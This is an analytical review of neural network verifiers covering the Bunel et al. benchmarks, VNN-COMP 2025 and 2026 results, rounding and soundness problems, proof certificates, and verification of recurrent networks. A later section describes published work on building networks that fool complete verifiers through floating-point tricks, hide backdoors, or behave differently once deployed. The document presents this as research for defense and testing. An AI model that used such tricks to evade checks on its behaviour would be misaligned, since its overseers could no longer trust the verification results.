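Most methods solved every collision query in about 10 seconds. Planet, Reluplex and MIPplanet were especially fast, while reluBaB was much slower than the rest. The network is shallow, so reluBaB gains little from the linear programs it solves after every split. These queries are useful for finding errors but hardly useful for comparing the speed of the good methods.

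On the 188 ACAS Xu queries, the best of the earlier methods was Reluplex, which settled 149 (79.26%) within two hours. BaBSB settled 185 (98.40%) within one hour. Bunel and colleagues report that BaBSB reached Reluplex's final percentage about two orders of magnitude sooner, which would be a minute or two.

The speedup claimed in the abstract comes from this comparison. It compares the time limits at which two methods settle the same share of the queries, and the 149 queries need not be the same ones for both methods. BaBSB was therefore not necessarily a hundred times as fast on a typical query.

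Reluplex's percentage also depends on the time limit. In the experiments of Katz and colleagues, Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours for each. Under a two-hour limit, many proofs of that length count as failures. Someone who can wait overnight to certify an aircraft component may care less about the percentage settled within two hours than about whether the tool finishes at all.

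Planet settled none of the ACAS Xu queries that had counterexamples. It finds a counterexample only after fixing every phase, whereas the branch-and-bound methods test random inputs along the way. Bunel and colleagues found these methods extremely efficient on such queries, although some remained unsolved. A single percentage of solved queries therefore does not show whether a method is useful for proofs but poor at finding errors.

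### Why the slower step wins

Bunel and colleagues also measured how long each method spends on one node of its search, using 20 of the ACAS Xu queries.

| Method | Average time per node |
|---|---|
| BaB | 2.11 s |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s |
| Planet | 0.0015 s |

At these rates, Planet can visit 4.8 million nodes in two hours and BaBSB about 4,000. BaBSB still settles far more queries because it can often prune a branch that Planet would have to split many more times.

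This is less surprising given that each additional level of splitting in a binary search tree can double the number of nodes. BaBSB takes about 1,200 times as long per node as Planet, and 1,200 is a little more than 2^10. The two methods therefore take the same time if BaBSB's better bounds close a branch just over ten levels earlier and Planet would otherwise have had to explore the whole subtree below it. If the bounds close the branch earlier than that, BaBSB is faster. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, the splits on ACAS Xu were nested 21 to 69 deep, which left plenty of room for such savings.

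The same tradeoff is unfavorable on the collision network. The search trees there are small, and reluBaB spends time computing precise bounds that the proof doesn't need.

The node times are only a rough guide because a node involves different work in each tool. A Reluplex node can include many repairs, and Planet learns clauses at one node that remove others. Some of the difference in node times also comes from the programming language and the linear-program solver.

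### Which changes helped

Because the new methods share most of their code, Bunel and colleagues could compare versions that differ in one component. BaBSB and BaB differ only in how they choose the input to split. BaBSB uses the fast dual bound to make this choice, which cut the number of nodes about tenfold and accounts for a significant part of its advantage. The average time per node did not rise, even though BaBSB evaluates ten possible halves before each split.

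BaB, which splits the inputs, and reluBaB, which splits the ReLUs, performed similarly on ACAS Xu, so splitting the inputs made little difference by itself. In 2018 it helped indirectly, because it leaves every part a simple box. The fast bound applies directly to a box, so BaBSB could use that bound to choose its splits.

Bunel and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to recomputing the bounds, because reluBaB did much better than Planet, which uses the same relaxation and the same kind of split. This comparison is less controlled than the other two, because Planet also differs from reluBaB in its linear-program solver, search order, learned clauses and lack of random sampling.

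Bunel and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate test that varies only whether the relaxation is rebuilt. They shrank the input region around the network's minimum and computed the lower bound both ways. For the collision network, the plotted bounds lie between 32 and 35, so the property holds either way. For an ACAS Xu network, the plot's scale runs from −100,000 to 1,000, and rebuilding the relaxation improves the bound far more than it does for the collision network. These findings fit the results on both data sets.

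Bunel and colleagues ran a similar test of the mixed-integer encoding on ACAS Xu. It was much slower with bounds from interval arithmetic than with bounds from Planet's relaxation. Replacing a neuron's two separate bounds with one constant also made it slower, but by less. Tjeng and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction on MNIST.

### Inputs, width and margin

In the PCAMNIST results, queries get harder with more inputs and with wider layers, which contain more ReLUs. A property that is true or false by a wide margin is easy to settle, while one close to the boundary can take much longer on a network of the same size. Ehlers's digit queries had already shown this effect of the margin for Planet, and the PCAMNIST results show it for several methods.

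Bunel and colleagues suggest that hard properties are intrinsically hard, since the curves for the different methods looked alike. That may be true, but the evidence for it is limited, because Planet, MIPplanet and the three branch-and-bound methods all rely on the triangle relaxation. A query on which this relaxation is loose will be hard for all five.

The design also has only one trained network for each combination of inputs, depth and width, and a different random initialisation might have produced one that was easier or harder to verify. The networks differ in how well they learned the task, with test accuracies from 87.3% to 98.84%. In the 2020 article, Bunel and colleagues advise care in generalising from such a small set. They note that MIPplanet's times on it were inconsistent, possibly because Gurobi changes its strategy with problem size.

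### Convolutional networks in the 2020 article

Reviewer 3 had asked for larger networks. For the journal article, Bunel and colleagues used an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained by Wong and Kolter's method, and a smaller one with the same structure and 1,226 ReLUs. Each query tested whether changing each pixel by up to ε could change the predicted label. They ran 1,000 queries on the large network, with ε from 0.14 to 0.175, and 1,200 on the small one, with ε from 0.11 to 0.14. The time limit was one hour.

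A preliminary round eliminated some methods before the main test. It used simple queries that MIPplanet could settle in 100 seconds and gave every other method the same limit. Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify failed on all of them. BaBSB, the clear winner on ACAS Xu, settled some but did far worse than MIPplanet, because images with 784 pixels have too many inputs for its way of splitting.

This left MIPplanet, BaBSR and ERAN. ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich, mainly computes fast approximate bounds but also has a complete mode based on integer programming.

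| | Network with 1,226 ReLUs | Network with 4,804 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Best on easy queries | Best throughout |
| MIPplanet | Slightly better than BaBSR on the hardest queries | Third |
| ERAN | Third | Second |

BaBSR loses its lead on the hard queries of the smaller network, and Bunel and colleagues suggest that this is due to the number of splits. A linear program takes 0.17 seconds on the small network and more than 5 seconds on the large one, so an hour allows about 21,000 of them on the small network and at most 720 on the large one. BaBSR scores ReLUs with a rough estimate that seems to work well for the first splits and less well later. On the large network, the search may reach the time limit before the estimate stops being useful. Bunel and colleagues present this as a conjecture and did not test it, for instance by switching to another rule late in the search.

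The preliminary round also limits what the results can show, because MIPplanet settled every query in it and no other method could have solved more. A tool that was stronger on other queries, such as those MIPplanet cannot solve, would have been eliminated before being tested on them. MIPplanet, for its part, had to use the same looser neuron ranges as BaBSR, because computing tight ones with linear programs would have taken too long. The results are therefore a fairer comparison of the two search procedures than of the best available version of each method.

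### TwinStream

Each TwinStream network contains two identical copies of a random network. Its output is the difference between the copies' outputs plus a constant margin, so it equals the margin for every input. The task in all 81 queries is to prove that this output is positive, which is obvious to anyone who knows how the networks were built.

The example with two inputs in [−2, 2] can be adapted to show why verifiers find this hard. Let s = x1 + x2, and let both copies consist of one ReLU:

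y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s) + 1

The triangle relaxation treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. At s = 0 it allows the first to output 0 and the second to output 2, which gives y = −1. Splitting on the first ReLU solves the problem at once if the verifier recomputes the ranges, because the phase of one copy determines the sign of s and therefore the phase of the other. This makes y exactly 1 in both parts. Halving the input ranges instead takes six boxes. With a margin of 0.1 rather than 1, it takes many more, because the boxes along the line s = 0 stay unresolved until the range of s in each is only about 0.4 wide.

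In the experiments by Bunel and colleagues, the methods that split inputs, BaB and BaBSB, did worst, as expected from this example. MIPplanet did best. BaBSR had trouble because its score is computed as if fixing one ReLU left the others unchanged, which is badly wrong when each ReLU has a twin. reluBaB spent too much time solving linear programs. BaBSRL, which tightens a single layer after each split, did better than BaBSR and reluBaB.

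The random weights make TwinStream artificial, but its structure occurs in practice. Katz and colleagues also placed two copies of a network side by side when they tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once.

TwinStream also exposed wrong answers. Every property in the data set is true, yet Reluplex reported counterexamples for several queries, which Bunel and colleagues counted as unsolved. The data set could not reveal the opposite mistake, calling a false property true, so a program that always answered "true" would have received a perfect score.

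### The wrong counterexamples from Gurobi

The sharpest criticism of the 2018 paper by Bunel and colleagues concerned BlackBox. Reviewer 1 read from a plot that Gurobi had returned invalid counterexamples for about 12% of the 500 collision queries, or about 60. Integer-programming solvers are known to make numerical errors, but the reviewer called a rate above 10% "unheard of" and wondered whether other findings were affected.

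The reviewer also guessed that the cause was numerical error. A solver of this kind can require an output to be at most zero, but not strictly less than zero, so it may return a solution at exactly zero. A slight numerical error then makes the real output positive. To test this, the reviewer proposed searching for outputs of at most −0.001.

The appendix of the 2020 article largely confirms this guess. Bunel and colleagues ran several versions of the mixed-integer encoding and of BlackBox on the collision queries. Only the versions that minimised the output settled every query correctly. The others finished in time, but they accepted any feasible solution and stopped as soon as they found one with the value zero. Some of these solutions were not valid counterexamples.

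Bunel and colleagues attribute the false counterexamples to large constants in the encoding, which can let the solver give a ReLU an output of, say, 0.001 when it should be 0. If this output has weight −1, the solver may report a network output of 0 when the real one is 0.001, so the supposed counterexample does not actually violate the property.

A solver that minimises continues past zero, so it usually reaches a point where such a small error no longer matters. This isn't guaranteed, because the search stops at any negative value, even a tiny one. The drawback of the reviewer's threshold of −0.001 is that if the solver finds nothing below it, the proof shows only that the output is at least −0.001, which is slightly weaker than the original property.

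The explanation accounts well for the errors of the mixed-integer versions but less completely for those of BlackBox, whose query contains no such constants unless Gurobi introduces them internally. Both the conference paper and the journal article state that BlackBox minimises the output, and the appendix reports that it then solves every collision query. Even after the revisions, the captions of the main plots in both publications contradict this by mentioning BlackBox's incorrect counterexamples, so a reader can't tell which version of BlackBox the plotted curve represents.

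These errors have little effect on the rest of the study. According to a caption in the 2020 article, all of BlackBox's errors occurred on properties that are false, so Gurobi gave the right verdict but an invalid counterexample. Bunel and colleagues observed no errors on ACAS Xu, and BlackBox was only a baseline. Checking the counterexamples exposed these errors, but the scoring had no such check for the verdict "true".

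### Unequal conditions

Reluplex and Planet solve their linear programs with GLPK, while MIPplanet and the new methods use Gurobi, which is generally faster. The 2018 paper mentions both solvers without comment. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues call the difference in solvers key and remind readers to take it into account. Their own methods have a disadvantage too, because they are written in Python, while Reluplex and Planet are in C++.

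The difference in linear-program solvers doesn't affect comparisons among BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB, which all use Gurobi. MIPplanet also uses Gurobi but settled fewer ACAS Xu queries than Reluplex, so a better solver can't be the whole reason for BaBSB's success. The hundredfold advantage over Reluplex is the least certain number. If Gurobi alone made a tenfold difference, the methods would account for only a factor of ten. The solver's actual share is unknown because the study did not include runs of Reluplex or Planet with Gurobi.

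Bunel and colleagues also compared their own methods with other people's tools, which can lead to uneven tuning even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, they found that Gurobi computes tight neuron ranges faster when it receives the network layer by layer, and they used this in their own methods. They ran the public versions of Planet and Reluplex.

Reviewer 2 thought the study considered too few rules for choosing a split and pointed to SCIP, a solver that includes many. The 2020 article by Bunel and colleagues added new rules but still reported no results for ReluVal, the other prominent input-splitting method, even though ReluVal had been tested on ACAS Xu. It therefore remains unclear whether BaBSB was the best input-splitting method of its time.

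The release of the code offsets some of these concerns, and Reviewer 2 called it a "huge" bonus. The oval-group repository contains scripts to regenerate the first version's data, convert queries between the tools' formats, and rerun the solvers. Anyone who suspects that a tool was compared unfairly can change its settings and rerun the comparison, though this requires a Gurobi licence.

The small size of the networks is harder to fix. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that the methods do not scale to the large networks used in most real applications. One also cannot simply extrapolate from results on small networks, since BaBSB came first on ACAS Xu but was eliminated in the preliminary round on MNIST.

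### What to check in a comparison

Anyone who wants to choose a verifier from a study like this one should find out:

- which linear-program solver, programming language and number of cores each tool used
- whether the people running the test had developed one of the tools, and how much they tuned the others
- how they selected the queries, and whether one competitor's results served as the filter
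- how many of the properties are true, how many are false, and by what margin
- whether the time limit cuts off proofs that a tool is known to finish
- how the scoring treats a wrong counterexample, and whether anything could expose a wrong verdict of "true"
- how closely the test networks match the one to be verified in number of inputs, depth and training method

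## Later comparisons and whether a verdict can be trusted

The people who ran the early comparisons had usually developed one of the tools. In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, teams submit their verifiers and the organizers run all of them on the same problems under published rules. The organizers are not entirely neutral, since developers of the competing tools CORA, NeuralSAT, nnenum and NNV help to write the reports. But anyone can inspect the result files and the scoring scripts.

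### Rules and scoring

An *instance* in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a *benchmark* is a set of related instances. Every tool reads the same files, with networks in the ONNX format and properties in the VNN-LIB format. Each team chooses its tool's settings and one of three equally priced cloud machines, two of which have a graphics processor (GPU). Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for form the regular track, and the rest form an extended track.

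A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and a timeout or "unknown" counts as zero. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Under these rules, a tool that is right with probability p gains on average

10p − 150(1 − p)

points by answering, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%. The penalty therefore discourages wild guesses, but a tool that is 95% sure still gains by answering.

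Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that declares the property false must supply a counterexample, which the organizers run through the network. As Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that tool's verdict counts as correct if and only if the counterexample is valid. A wrong "true" verdict loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise it earns the same 10 points as a correct verdict.

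SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs by local optimization, and returns "true" if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025 it still received the full 100 points on two regular benchmarks, where it returned "true" for 74 properties without proving any of them.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. The regular track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 instances, 186 of them on the ACAS Xu networks.

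| Tool | Score in 2025 | Instances solved | ACAS Xu instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 185 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 183 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 110 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 186 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 161 |

Ranking tools by score can give a different order than ranking them by the number of instances solved. NNV finished ahead of nnenum although it solved almost 500 fewer instances. One reason is that SafeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, contains 1,080 of the 2,699 instances but has no more weight in the score than any other benchmark.

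On ACAS Xu, three tools settled every instance within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, finding 139 properties true and 47 false. Reluplex had needed more than two days for property 6 and had timed out on property 7. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since Reluplex did not use a GPU or dozens of processor cores.

The organizers presented the results of the next edition in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank α,β-CROWN first again and count the answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

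| Tool | Score in 2026 | Instances solved | Wrong or without a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used an AI coding agent, Claude Code, to write the second-place newcomer, Vibecheck, over two months. The verifier combines bound propagation, integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. The zero in the last column means that no other tool found a valid counterexample to any of its 1,947 "true" verdicts, not that anyone has checked the proofs.

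Another newcomer, SuperSimple, serves as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, but it never splits a problem into smaller ones. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, which suggests that most of them require splitting. On a benchmark proposed by the CORA team, SuperSimple solved 147 instances and the best tools solved 152, so that benchmark hardly distinguishes between verifiers any more.

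### How α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT search

α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound but computes its bounds without a linear-program solver. Like the fast dual bound of Wong and Kolter, it passes linear functions backwards through the network. A GPU can do this for many parts of the search at once. The α in the name refers to the slope of the lower line at each undecided ReLU. Wong and Kolter fixed this slope in advance, while α,β-CROWN adjusts it by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

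The β brings the chosen phases into the calculation. In the example with two ReLUs, where s ranges over [−4, 4], suppose the search has turned a on, so that a = s and s ≥ 0. A backward pass that ignores the condition s ≥ 0 gives a ≥ −4, the minimum of s over the whole box. But for any β ≥ 0, the term βs cannot be negative in this part of the search, so

a ≥ s − βs.

With β = 1, the right side is 0 for every input, and the bound is exact. Gradient ascent adjusts β the same way it adjusts the slopes.

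The developers have since added several refinements. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) uses linear bounds to cut away parts of the input region where no counterexample can lie. If the pass shows that y ≥ 2x + 1 for x in [−1, 1] and the property is y > 0, a counterexample must have x ≤ −1/2, so the verifier can drop three quarters of the interval. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this can more than halve the time needed to verify stability conditions for neural controllers.

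NeuralSAT keeps the search method of the 2017 tools. Like Planet, it assigns phases step by step and learns a clause from each conflict. The main change is that it checks whether the chosen phases still allow a counterexample by bounding the network with a GPU-based abstraction, and calls Gurobi only where it needs linear programs. The developers emphasize that NeuralSAT needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, which matters to users who cannot spend weeks choosing settings.

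The two designs have since moved closer together. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe an addition to α,β-CROWN that derives new linear constraints from parts of the search it has already eliminated. In the mixed-integer encoding, a learned clause that forbids ReLUs a and b from both being on becomes δa + δb ≤ 1, where each δ is 1 if its ReLU is on. This constraint can tighten the bounds throughout the rest of the search.

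### Why some very large networks are tractable

The networks in the 2025 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The results of α,β-CROWN show that parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimensions | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
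| cGAN, image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| TLL, lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The image generators and the lattice networks have only a few inputs, so a verifier can split the input region, as it can for ACAS Xu. VGG16 has far more inputs, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. Such a small region probably leaves most ReLUs fixed in one phase, and Tjeng and colleagues had found that the number of undecided ReLUs matters more than the total. The VGG16 result is therefore no evidence that tools can verify arbitrary properties of a network that size.

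The low rates on the image classifiers also need careful interpretation. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these benchmarks and removed the images that simple bounds could already verify, so the remaining instances are harder than a random sample. In 2025 the same team proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks, one of them with outside researchers. This gives the team some influence over what the competition measures, although the vote on the regular track limits that influence.

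### No recurrent or continuous-time networks

None of the 25 benchmarks scored in 2025 was a recurrent or continuous-time network. Most were fully connected or convolutional, and the others included transformers, binarized networks and a power-systems network with trigonometric functions. A separate yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, covers feed-forward networks that control continuous-time systems.

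Two VNN-COMP benchmarks are closely related to control. One, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a quadrotor controller. Its proposers trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate the quadrotor's motion and combined it with the controller. The other, cersyve, involves checking neural safety certificates, which are functions meant to guarantee that a controlled system stays within a safe set. Both benchmarks turn a question about behavior over time into a condition that a feed-forward network must meet at every state in a region, so the verifier does not have to follow a trajectory.

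Some competing tools accept recurrent networks. The library behind α,β-CROWN supports them, and NNV also handles networks defined by differential equations. But a high rank in the competition is not evidence that a tool works well on these networks.

### Tools that solve different instances

A single ranking also hides differences in what each tool does well. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared CPU-based and GPU-based verifiers on robustness properties of 79 networks, without adapting each tool to each benchmark. No verifier was best on every instance, and running several together could settle more instances than relying on one. Most of the verifiers supported only ReLU networks.

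König and colleagues measure how much a tool adds to a *portfolio*, a set of verifiers run side by side. A tool's *marginal contribution* is the number of instances the full portfolio solves minus the number it solves without that tool. The *Shapley value* averages the tool's contribution over every order in which one could add the tools.

CORA and nnenum provide an example from the 2025 competition. CORA solved all 100 instances of SAT ReLU, a benchmark of encoded Boolean formulas, while nnenum solved 44. On 150 instances from malware classifiers, nnenum solved 137 and CORA 97. Assume that nnenum solved every malware instance that CORA did, which is the least favorable case for combining them:

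| | CORA | nnenum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | 197 | 181 | 237 |
| Marginal contribution | 56 | 40 | – |
| Shapley value | 126.5 | 110.5 | – |

CORA's Shapley value is the average of 197, its contribution when it is added first, and 56, its contribution when it is added after nnenum. The two tools' Shapley values add up to 237, so they divide the credit for the whole portfolio. Marginal contributions can be misleading when tools are similar. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum all solved every instance, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, although a user needs at least one of them. The Shapley value would give them equal credit.

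A lower-ranked tool may be the better choice for a particular network, and running two different tools is often better than giving one of them twice the time. Running several also provides a partial check, since a valid counterexample from one tool shows that another tool's "true" verdict is wrong.

### How rounding leads to wrong verdicts

Most proofs about neural networks concern exact real numbers, while computers round. The difference is usually tiny, but a network can magnify it. Consider a network with one input x in [0.6, 1], a constant M = 100,000,000, and the output

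y = ReLU(x + M) − M.

In exact arithmetic, y = x, so the property y ≥ 0.5 is true. In single precision, the 32-bit format in which many networks run, neighbouring numbers near M are 8 apart, so x + M rounds to M and the output is 0 for every input in the region. A verifier that is correct for real arithmetic will therefore report that the property holds, even though the network always violates it when run in single precision.

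The error can also occur in the verifier. If the verifier uses single precision, it computes an output of 0 and may report that the property y ≤ 0.5 holds. On a machine that uses double precision, the output is almost exactly x, and the property is false for every x in the region.

This example is artificial, but Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too. They searched for inputs at which a network was only just robust according to the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, a complete verifier. A small rounding error is enough to reverse the verdict in such cases, and they found adversarial inputs that the verifier had ruled out. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

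In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) considered a supplier who wants to deceive the user. They built networks whose actual robustness differs radically from the robustness that a complete verifier computes, and used the same trick to hide a backdoor in a network. A very small random change to the weights defends against this attack. In the example above, changing one of the two constants by a thousandth of a percent would leave a difference of 1,000, which any verifier would detect. Zombori and colleagues still expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

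Rounding every bound outwards, as ReluVal does, prevents the verifier's own rounding errors from excluding a true value, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-valued output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network may compute. Practical soundness is harder to achieve because floating-point results depend on the order of operations. In single precision, if M is large enough relative to x, (x + M) − M is 0, while x + (M − M) is x. Different processors and libraries add numbers in different orders, and on a GPU the order can vary from one run to the next.

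Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of their environment and behave differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A user who trusts the source of a network faces a smaller risk, because ordinary weights rarely cancel in this way. In that case, a property proved with a margin larger than the deployed code's rounding error also holds for that code. But this requires a reliable bound on the error, which testing a few inputs does not provide.

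### Planted counterexamples

Besides rounding, ordinary bugs can cause wrong verdicts, since verifiers are large programs. In 2024, for example, the α,β-CROWN team found that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on vision transformers. Brix and colleagues report that Marabou had passed the problem to Gurobi, which could declare it infeasible even when counterexamples were expected. This error is more serious than the invalid counterexamples from Gurobi in the study by Bunel and colleagues, because the user has no input to test.

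Such bugs are hard to find when nobody knows the right answer. SoundnessBench, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), solves this problem by planting counterexamples. Its designers train a network so that a chosen input in the region violates the property, and also train it to resist the usual attacks that search for such inputs. A verifier that declares the property true must then be wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample. The benchmark exposed bugs in state-of-the-art verifiers and bugs the researchers had inserted deliberately.

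The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 false properties. The organizers scored every benchmark twice. Under strict scoring, a counterexample could refute another tool's proof only if it violated the property on the organizers' machine with no tolerance. The second method allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because the same input sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware.

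| Tool | "False" verdicts | "True" verdicts | Points, strict | Points, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

In the strict tables, CORA received credit for 18 proofs even though α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to the same properties. With the tolerance of a millionth, CORA was penalized for those proofs instead. α,β-CROWN had a perfect result, but its developers had proposed the benchmark and knew that every property was false.

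The same problem affected real classifiers. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as true and took first place under strict scoring, although α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 properties. When scored with the tolerance, 19 of NNV's verdicts counted as wrong, and its total for the benchmark fell from 1,900 points to −1,140. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the score tables do not separate that method's verdicts from proofs.

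A tolerance can also penalize a correct proof. If an output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.9999999, the property holds, but an input that reaches this maximum counts as a counterexample under a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Earlier editions also allowed tolerances on the input region, which changes the problem.

For 2026, the organizers required the input of every counterexample to lie exactly within the region. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof. Under this rule, which Ladner and colleagues call a compromise, two tools can still earn points for opposite verdicts on the same instance. A score of 10 on an instance near the boundary therefore does not establish that the tool's verdict is right.

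For SAT ReLU, the designer generates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable Boolean formulas and turns them into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The correct answers are therefore known without the use of hidden counterexamples. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers. Such a test can reveal a bug, but passing it gives limited assurance about networks with a very different structure.

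### Proofs that another program can check

A more direct response is to make the verifier justify every "true" verdict. When linear constraints have no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, which serves as a short justification. In the example with two ReLUs and the property y > −5, the upper sides of the two triangles, each with weight 1, add up to a + b ≤ 4, while a counterexample requires a + b ≥ 5. A certificate contains the weights and their corresponding constraints. A program can check it by confirming the ranges used to build the triangles and adding a few fractions, which is much simpler than running the verifier and requires no rounding.

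If the verifier splits the problem, the proof needs a certificate for every branch and a check that the branches cover all cases. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network for property 1 on ACAS Xu, so such a proof would contain tens of thousands of certificates.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates based on Farkas' lemma to Marabou. On ACAS Xu, they succeeded in almost all cases and reported only a small increase in running time. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) proposed a format that several kinds of verifier can share. It records the tree of ReLU phases that the search explored, and a separate checker confirms that no branch contains a counterexample. Recording the tree adds little work for the verifier, but the checker has to do more.

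After proving a property with linear bounds, alabsystems' recent tool *ny* recomputes the bounds with exact fractions and writes a certificate for an external checker. Its developer reports that a proof checker has also confirmed all 50 "true" verdicts on SAT ReLU. But ordinary certificates are available only for fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons, and alabsystems turns them off in competition mode so that the tool can verify as many instances as possible.

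Even a certificate in exact arithmetic does not close the gap that Szász and colleagues describe. To guarantee the behavior of the deployed system, a user must also bound its rounding error or verify the exact sequence of machine operations.

VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for "true" verdicts. Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. It would let the organizers reject a "true" verdict that lacks a proof, even when no other tool can refute it.

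## Recurrent networks in discrete time: what unrolling keeps and what it loses

A recurrent network has a memory. In discrete time it runs in steps, and at each step its neurons receive a new input together with the values they had one step earlier. With n ReLU neurons, the update is

h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b),

where x_t is the input at step t and h_t, the *hidden state*, is the vector of neuron values. W and U hold the weights, b the biases, and h_0 is usually zero. A further layer computes the output from h_t. The smallest example is a single neuron that adds each input to its old value:

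v_t = ReLU(v_{t−1} + x_t).

The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the values 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

Feed-forward verifiers cannot handle the loop from the hidden state h back to itself. But if the property concerns a fixed number of steps T, one can copy the network once per step and connect each copy's hidden state to the next copy. This *unrolled* network is feed-forward, and its input is the whole sequence x_1, …, x_T. Every layer is still linear or a ReLU, so the network is piecewise-linear and every method described so far applies to it. A complete verifier remains complete, and a counterexample is a sequence of inputs.

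### The price in neurons and phases

Unrolling a network of n neurons over T steps produces nT ReLUs with up to 2^(nT) phase patterns, because the copies of a neuron share weights but each has its own phase. A network of 16 neurons has up to 65,536 patterns for one step and about 3 × 10^38 for eight. If a new input arrives at every step, the number of input dimensions also grows by a factor of T, which removes the main advantage of splitting the input region.

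Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, introduced unrolling as a verification method and gave two constructions. *Input on Start* multiplies all inputs by U in the first layer and carries the products forward until they are needed. *Input on Demand* carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one at its own step. The units that carry these values must be linear, but the paper's definitions give every hidden unit a ReLU. Taken literally, those definitions would replace a negative input with 0 before it reached its step.

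In the test case, a recurrent network with 16 ReLUs pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. A ReLU network approximated the pendulum's motion. The initial angle lay between 0 and π/64 and the initial angular velocity between 0 and 0.3, so the queries had only these two uncertain values, regardless of the number of time steps T. The property to verify was that the pendulum leans no more than ε to the left after T steps. For T = 3 and ε = π/70, the tool, RNSVerify, found a counterexample in which the network keeps pushing left while the pendulum falls that way.

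The horizons ran from one to eight steps. At eight steps, Input on Start took between four and twelve minutes, and Input on Demand less than a second. In the results, Input on Demand was faster only from four steps up, although Akintunde and colleagues write that it was faster in all cases. The difference in time comes from the size of the integer program, which at eight steps had 11,130 variables with Input on Start and 4,970 with Input on Demand, compared with 273 for one step. Both counts grow faster than the number of steps because the procedure encodes the network's whole history again at each step, so eight steps need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer.

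### How bounds loosen from step to step

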